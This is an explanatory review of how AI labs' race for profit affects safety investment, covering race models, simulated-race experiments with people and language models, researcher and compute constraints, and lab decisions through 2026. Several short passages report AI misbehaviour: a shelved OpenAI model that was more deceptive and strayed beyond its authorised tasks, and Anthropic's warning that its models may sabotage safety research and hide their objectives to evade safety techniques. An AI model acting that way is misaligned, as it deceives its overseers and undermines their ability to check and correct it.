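The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each lab count all the danger it adds. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that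 ignores most of the danger gives more weight to the prize. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's share of the improvement would be 69 percent when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, with an average of 44 percent.

Racing labs offset part of the benefit of a safety research requirement by putting all their remaining compute into capabilities research. Raising each lab's safety share from the baseline 5 percent of compute to 25 percent therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same 25 percent share, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. An agreement to audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would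 not remove their incentive to race.

One lab's restraint also does much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the common pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Labs would slow to the common pace without a rule if they all published their capabilities findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish with delays, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

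Many of these numbers are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the chance to 40 percent, and used this to set how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate, the growth of compute and the 50 percent research share, then chose the strength of the contest that would make racing labs pick that share. The 69 months is a result. If the race took less than about 13 months, or carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no strength of contest would produce the assumed research share.

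The model is also a weak guide to the split between capabilities and safety, because it fixes the safety share. Labs in the model speed up research by diverting compute from serving customers, which earns them no income. If labs could choose their safety share, they would move customers' compute into safety as well. The results show how a prize can speed up capabilities research, but not whether labs would cut safety research to win it.

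### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. It analysed choices by 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

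A winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which they measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

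The design may help explain the first result. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe in a single round. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, playing Unsafe once carries a setback risk of about 7 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 10 percent when it is 90 percent. The player can expect roughly 100 units in either case, compared with 59 if both players always play Safe.

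In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next choice. When the players were tied and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the models in which each lab's rushing gives the other a reason to rush.

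The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, those further behind were estimated to choose Unsafe less often. Harris and Vickers predicted that a follower would try less hard than a leader, and this experiment doesn't settle which tendency is stronger.

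The experiment also cannot show that a larger prize makes people less careful, because the prize was 100 units in every race and everyone had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the danger to others that is central to most models of AI races.

### What language models did in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the game with language models in place of people. They compared 60 recorded plays from each of seven models with 340 of the human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

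Models and people with similar averages could still behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted people's choices, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind, and two Gemini models' depended more on the maximum risk. Each model also stayed within a narrower range of behaviour than people did.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently raise or lower the Unsafe rate. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of rounds when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

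Some models may not have understood the game well. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues asked an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about it. The model's answers were correct 97 percent of the time on the rules but only 22 percent of the time on how a move would change the race. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters changed its choices, even though the game was the same. These results show how particular models respond to particular instructions, but they are poor evidence about what companies would do, because the models had no real stake in the prize.

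### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They use this to explain why anyone keeps building a technology they consider dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, disputes this explanation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects it, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

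A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Two labs share a prize of 100 equally if both race or neither does, and a lab that races alone wins all of it. A catastrophe destroys the prize and may impose a further loss on each lab. In the first row below, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one lab races and 40 percent if both do. In the other two rows, it is 60 percent if one lab races and 80 percent if both do.

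| Further cost of catastrophe to each lab | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with lower risk | 50 | 80 | 0 | 30 | Always race |
| 0, with higher risk | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100, with higher risk | 50 | −20 | −60 | −70 | Never race |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each lab would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In the third, a lab should hold back even if its rival races, because the prize isn't worth the added risk of catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument about governments. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, the race is also more likely to cause a war between great powers.

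One reply is that the second row of the table is dangerous enough, because labs that don't trust each other will still race and end up with 10 each instead of 50. Fudenberg and Koh reached the same conclusion about hazards between their two limits, where racing can last even though both firms would prefer to stop. Agreements and inspection are more useful here than in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that can see its rival holding back has no reason to cheat.

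Another reply is that a company may not count a catastrophe as far worse than losing the prize, as the lab in the third row does. A company guided only by its shareholders' investment can lose no more than it is worth, so its losses may match the first or second row while the public's match the third. The objection is therefore stronger for governments, and for founders and employees who care about their own survival, than for a company that considers only profit.

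## What limits how fast safety research can grow

A lab that spends more on safety has to find trained people, compute and problems that researchers know how to work on. If any of these is scarce, much of the extra money only raises its price. Acemoglu's formula for directed technical change allows for this through η, which compares how many inventions a dollar of research buys in two fields. If a dollar starts to buy more capabilities research, capabilities advance relative to safety even if customer demand stays the same.

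### When money raises wages

Most research spending pays salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that the supply of scientists responds little to pay, so when the US government funds more research, much of the money goes into higher wages. Conventional estimates of how well such funding works may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high.

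Pay rose most in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*. A general boom in engineering is therefore less likely to explain the rise.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay attracts 0.5 percent more safety researchers. If everyone who funds safety research doubles their budget, pay rises by about 59 percent and the number of researchers by only about 26 percent. If a 1 percent rise in pay instead attracts 2 percent more researchers, doubling the budgets raises pay by about 26 percent and the number of researchers by about 59 percent.

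AI safety may be closer to the second case than physics was, because many capabilities researchers have the skills to do safety work. A lab can reassign its own staff in weeks. It can also hire safety researchers from elsewhere, but that raises its safety spending more than it raises the world's supply of safety research. The paper *Defensive Hiring* finds that industries where established firms spend more on research see fewer new firms, and that the link is stronger where researchers are harder to find.

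Goolsbee also found that government funding raises costs for firms that receive none of it, since they have to match the higher wages. Expected profits from AI can likewise raise costs for safety research outside the labs. A nonprofit with $10 million for salaries can employ 40 researchers at $250,000 each. If labs competing for capabilities researchers push salaries up to $400,000, the nonprofit can employ only 25 and does less research on the same budget.

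Training more people avoids this problem, but slowly. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that subsidies for companies' research, such as tax credits, work only if universities produce more scientists in response. A lab's expected profits can multiply in a year, which is much less time than a doctorate takes.

### Taking compute from customers or from capabilities research

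Compute is easier to move than people. In the paper on frontier compute, Gan compares the two places a lab could take more compute from for safety. The 18-month scenario is the same as in Gan's model of the race, but here a regulator seeks the lowest possible chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose.

Taking the compute from customers gives them less service during those 18 months without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before it arrives but also exposes people to the risks of existing models for longer. On Gan's numbers, the extra learning matters more, so a point of compute taken from capabilities research removes 25 percent more risk than a point taken from customers.

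Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research will no longer need once the scenario ends. Which source of compute requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use.

| Use of the freed compute | Customers' share afterwards | Risk removed per unit of lost service, taking from customers | Risk removed per unit of lost service, taking from capabilities research | Cheaper source |
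|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all of it | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

The two sources of extra safety compute are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute. In Gan's main case, customers can use all of it, so the extra safety compute should come from customers.

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in this case, where customers may lose services worth up to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, a lab that kept its split constant could raise safety's share of compute from 5 to about 15 percent, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 58 percent. The rest of the fall comes from shifting compute to safety early. The lab starts by devoting more than a third of its compute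 to safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capabilities are halfway to their endpoint. Early safety research reduces all later risk, and customers lose less at the start because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

These results depend heavily on how the model represents safety research. Gan assumed that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the scenario. If the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe under the constant split is about 99 percent.

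The model also leaves out staffing. A lab that followed the best plan would start by giving safety about seven times as much compute as before, and would need enough people, or capable enough AI agents, to run useful experiments on it. The model's square root allows for some waste, but not for a shortage of researchers. If safety researchers are as hard to find as Goolsbee's scientists, the 51 percent figure is too optimistic.

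The advice to take compute from customers also reverses when capabilities research uses more than about 64 percent of compute. Above that share, losing one percentage point delays research so little that research becomes the better source, whatever customers could use later. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may be in this position. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research. The research share could still be below 64 percent, because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use.

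A lab guided by profit might choose differently from Gan's regulator. Anthropic has more demand for its compute than it can meet, and it describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it gives up sales to keep chips for research, and so values those chips at more than the revenue they would earn. A new safety project therefore has to be worth more to the lab than the capabilities research it displaces, not just more than the price of the chips. This becomes harder as a commercial threshold approaches.

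### What AI agents can do for safety research

AI agents could relieve the shortage of people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

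Each of the ten failures came with a measure of success, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. Much safety research consists of turning a vague worry into something measurable, which this study did not test. Methods that work in small models may also fail in larger ones.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different skill in *TASTE*, in which a model picks the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60 percent, when guessing would get 46. Baig and colleagues estimated that humans would agree 77 percent of the time, so the task is hard for people too. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by ten points, but the results do not show this kind of judgement improving along with other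 abilities.

If AI agents can run experiments but can't choose which ones to run, people have to choose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of several bottlenecks that could slow AI research. It could also make capabilities and safety research grow at different speeds. Suppose choosing experiments takes 20 percent of the time in capabilities research and 50 percent in safety research, and AI then makes everything else ten times as fast. Capabilities projects would go about 3.6 times as fast and safety projects about 1.8 times as fast. Both would become cheaper, but the cost of a safety project relative to a capabilities project would roughly double.

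These percentages are invented, and *TASTE* can't supply real ones because it includes only safety proposals. Models may be just as bad at judging capabilities proposals. The argument that safety is at a disadvantage rests on how each field measures success. A capabilities researcher can often use a benchmark score or a sales figure, while a safety researcher may be worried about behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

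### How much AI speeds up capabilities research

The most detailed outside evidence on capabilities research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

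*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought recent progress could plausibly be about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other labs. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

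METR measured how quickly models improve, but not how much research each employee does. In a personal note published by METR, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate this from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. The staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, but others at METR disagree.

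More productive researchers also need more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show the effect:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles researchers' effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by about 46 percent. An additional chip also becomes 46 percent more useful, because researchers have more ideas to test on it. A lab that can buy chips at a constant price should therefore double its research compute too, which would double the rate of progress.

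In that case, AI assistance directly accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up and the added compute for 45 percent. If this split applies to METR's 80 percent, AI assistance accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but labs use training compute to produce models, and Tadepalli is discussing the compute they use to test ideas.

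Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of how much research compute it added. The result also changes if chips become harder to get. If the cost of an extra chip doubles whenever the lab doubles its research compute, the lab should respond to twice the labour with only about 28 percent more compute. AI assistance would then account for 78 percent of the combined effect of AI assistance and added compute, instead of 55 percent. It is also reasonable to credit AI with the added compute if the lab would not have bought it without AI assistance.

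However the credit divides, higher returns on research compute affect safety's share. Suppose a lab gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, about what Anthropic estimated for itself. Suppose also that the formula applies to both safety and capabilities, and that the lab divides compute so that the last chip is equally valuable to the lab in either field.

| Whose productivity AI doubles | Safety's share of research compute |
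|---|---|
| Neither field's | 6% |
| Capabilities researchers only | 3% |
| Safety researchers only | 11% |
| Both | 6% |

AI assistance therefore reduces safety's share in this example only if it helps capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. In all of these cases, the two groups still compete for compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research about 9 percent more productive. They think this effect is growing, but it would have to reach about 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself, so by this estimate labs still need more people and compute to keep accelerating.

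### How to tell whether the two fields differ

METR's assessment and Chen and colleagues' study of automated safety researchers can't show whether AI helps safety research or capabilities research more. METR measured the progress of a whole company's models over many months, while Chen and colleagues measured whether agents could fix ten chosen problems. Both also relied mainly on tasks with clear answers, where AI should be most useful in either field.

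A direct comparison would give the same agents equal time and compute on matched safety and capabilities projects, including some without a ready-made score. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which agent or person had produced them. The comparison would have to include the effort of checking the work, since a safety method that only appears to succeed may be worse than none. A version of *TASTE* with capabilities proposals would show whether models judge proposals better in one field than in the other.

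Labs could also compare how much their safety and capabilities teams achieve per researcher and per unit of compute before and after adopting a new model. If capabilities teams gained more, capabilities research would become relatively cheaper, giving labs a reason to invest in it beyond any incentive from expected profit. If safety teams gained more, a lab could get more safety research for the same money, but one that wanted only to meet a fixed safety standard might spend the savings on capabilities instead.

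## How AI companies divided their resources as the commercial stakes rose

Labs publish little about how they divide their resources. The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. Most of the other evidence comes from press reports, former employees and the labs' own policies, and it mainly concerns individual decisions rather than budgets.

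### What Anthropic's 6 percent measures

Anthropic's estimate leaves out work that improves both capabilities and safety, IT之家 reports. It also leaves out the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which screen requests for misuse. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative. This narrow count is more useful for studying profit than a broad one, which would be higher, perhaps much higher.

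News reports disagree about what another figure in the same disclosure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety, while EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. If IT之家 is right, safety had about twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of research in general, so automation was not obviously displacing safety work. The figure does not measure safety research at all if EconoTimes is right.

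A single week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical of its month. Suppose a large training run takes half of a lab's research compute and safety takes 6 percent. When the run ends, the lab lends those chips to customers for a week. Safety's share of research compute rises to 12 percent, although safety researchers use as many chips as before.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But the company calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks.

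Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its spending on compute for safety research. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and compute and infrastructure cost 48 percent of that, or about $7.8 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). At least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research and 6 percent of it went to safety, Anthropic spent about $340 million on safety compute in those six months.

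Anthropic spent only about $430 million on compute for all purposes in 2023, so the dollar amount it spends on safety has almost certainly risen, whatever has happened to the share. Even if the $340 million is twice the true figure, safety spending could have fallen only if Anthropic had devoted most of its 2023 compute to safety.

### Staff, papers and outside money

Over the same period, AGI safety staff reportedly declined at OpenAI and grew at Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the number of people working on AGI safety at the company from about 30 to about 16. That month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024.

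Stephen McAleese, who counts staff organisation by organisation, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster, by more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, but it also outpaced staff in general. 虎嗅网 reports that the company's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. Determining whether safety has lost ground to capabilities would require comparing the number of researchers working on each at the same labs.

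Estimates of the share of AI papers that concern safety depend heavily on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, classed about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI papers and found that about one in eight concerned safety or reliability.

Richard Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) how a safety label can mislead. They combined many language models' results on ordinary capability tests into one score per model, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, so a lab could expect a better safety result just from building a more capable model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models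 did worse.

A lab that counted every project aimed at tests like TruthfulQA as safety research could report rising safety investment while doing what it would have done for its customers anyway. Anthropic guards against this by leaving out overlapping work, provided that whoever classifies the projects applies the exclusion strictly.

Labs also fund outside safety research, but the sums have been small. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants that December. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. That year, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

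Higher expected profits can increase safety funding outside an AI lab even if they reduce safety's share of spending inside it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its controlling foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion and committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, though it did not say how much would go to safety research. The foundation could make this commitment only because investors expected OpenAI to earn enormous profits.

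### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The labs' best-known decisions about safety came while their revenue and valuations were growing very quickly. Anthropic's figures show how quickly.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | about $430 million | about $7.3 billion | about $7.8 billion |
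| Valuation | $4.1 billion (May) | $183 billion (September) | $965 billion (by early June) |

In 2023, Anthropic's compute cost more than ten times its revenue, so investors funded almost all of its research in the hope of later profit. By 2026, its revenue was more than twice the cost of its compute. OpenAI grew from a larger base.

In July 2023, eight months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It set up a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

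Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to using the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had promised it.

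The promise covered a fifth of only the compute OpenAI had already secured, so the company could keep it while safety's share of the total shrank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, about 400,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total, or 20,000 chips, would have been 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and just over 1 percent at the end of 2025. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the promised amount and both percentages.

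The episode fits the theory that profit draws resources away from safety. ChatGPT had made compute much more valuable to OpenAI's business, and the team that lost out was working on a problem no customer paid to solve. But Sutskever had also voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever's team might have lost influence for that reason even at a less profitable company.

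### Less time for testing

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test new models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

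Automation can make up for a shorter test period when the tests have already been designed. If software can put 10,000 prepared questions to a model in an afternoon, a shorter period may involve more testing than a longer one did. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because testers find those by using a model and following up on anything strange. This can take weeks, so a tester who would have found a problem in the eighth week will miss it if testing ends after the first.

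Safety documentation also lagged behind product launches. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Until then, customers had to choose the product without evidence they might have used to judge its safety, though the delay did not make the model itself more dangerous.

### Policies that refer to competitors

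Several labs account for their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its policy that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to adjust only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

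In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay about the change, the company replaced the commitment with a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular reports on risk, and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the industry. In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

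Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The models of racing partly support this argument, since in Gan's simulation one lab's restraint did much less than a rule that applied to every lab. But every lab can make the same argument, and none will pause if they all do.

Anthropic's critics and defenders can both cite the same facts. A lab that cared only about profit would drop a promise that might one day keep its best model off the market, but so might a lab that cared only about the public, if it believed that less careful rivals would otherwise lead the field. The fundraising happened at the same time, but that doesn't show which motive mattered more.

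On June 4, 2026, three days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The company argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but said it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Fortune (2026) thought such an agreement unlikely with three of the main labs preparing to sell shares, and without an agreement Anthropic's offer would not commit it to pausing.

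These policy changes show that labs' willingness to slow down depends partly on what their rivals do, which is an assumption in the racing models. None of the changes shows that a lab reduced its safety investment.

### Models that labs held back

Labs have also given up sales for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The danger was more than a marketing claim. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

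Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Waiting about two months to release a model of this class probably cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company with spare chips, because Anthropic was short of compute and could earn money by using its chips for something else.

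Anthropic lost business more directly in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has told investors that other customers may delay purchases because of the dispute. The refusal may have pleased some customers and employees, but it is hard to explain as a way to maximise short-term profit.

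OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said in September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

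The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a launch at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It's weaker evidence about safety work that customers don't pay for, because businesses want an agent that doesn't deceive them or exceed its instructions. A model with those faults might have lost OpenAI more customers than the delay did.

Anthropic announced another delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each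 new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so its staff can improve their methods and use them in the next training run. Other labs also have no obligation to wait.

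The estimate does not measure the value of six weeks of extra work on security and alignment. Even a delay that hardly changes the date of dangerous AI could be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious flaw. But the delay would shift investment toward safety only to the extent that Anthropic moved compute and staff there from capabilities. If the chips went to other capabilities experiments, safety's share would stay the same.

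Amodei has also argued that competition can improve safety. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this is a plausible way for a lab to benefit from safety work that customers ignore. It works only for practices that candidates can see and care about, and Amodei still calls the race to the bottom "very real". He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead, though he has a strong interest in saying so.

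### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times on a draft of the prospectus, found that risks filled nearly a third of the draft's roughly 300 pages, more than twice the space given to describing the business. Companies can be sued for concealing serious risks, so their lawyers have reason to list even remote ones, and a long list doesn't show how much management worries about each. But companies can also be penalized for misleading investors, so they have more reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a blog post.

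*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic warned that any safety incident or controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the company. If that is true, safety becomes more valuable to Anthropic as its revenue grows, because it has more sales to lose. As in the two-field illustration, that would limit or prevent a fall in safety's share of resources.

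The same warning also shows that the company has an incentive to avoid the appearance of danger as well as danger itself, because a controversy can hurt it even if its models were not at fault. Anthropic added that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny and could hold it to stricter requirements than less transparent competitors. A company in this position has a commercial reason to fix its models but also a reason to publish less about them, which would weaken assurance that they are safe.

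Insurance is unlikely to make up for this. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers normally give companies a reason to be careful by charging more for greater risks, but they can't set proper premiums for damage they couldn't cover.

Anthropic disclosed that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". It warned that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. If so, Anthropic could devote a larger share of its compute to safety and still learn less about whether its models are safe.

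Reuters identified a paradox in Anthropic's claim that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, because more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Anthropic's argument may be right, since better models can help with safety research. But a lab could use the same argument to describe almost any capabilities project as an investment in safety. An outsider who accepted it without limits would have no way to tell the two kinds of spending apart.

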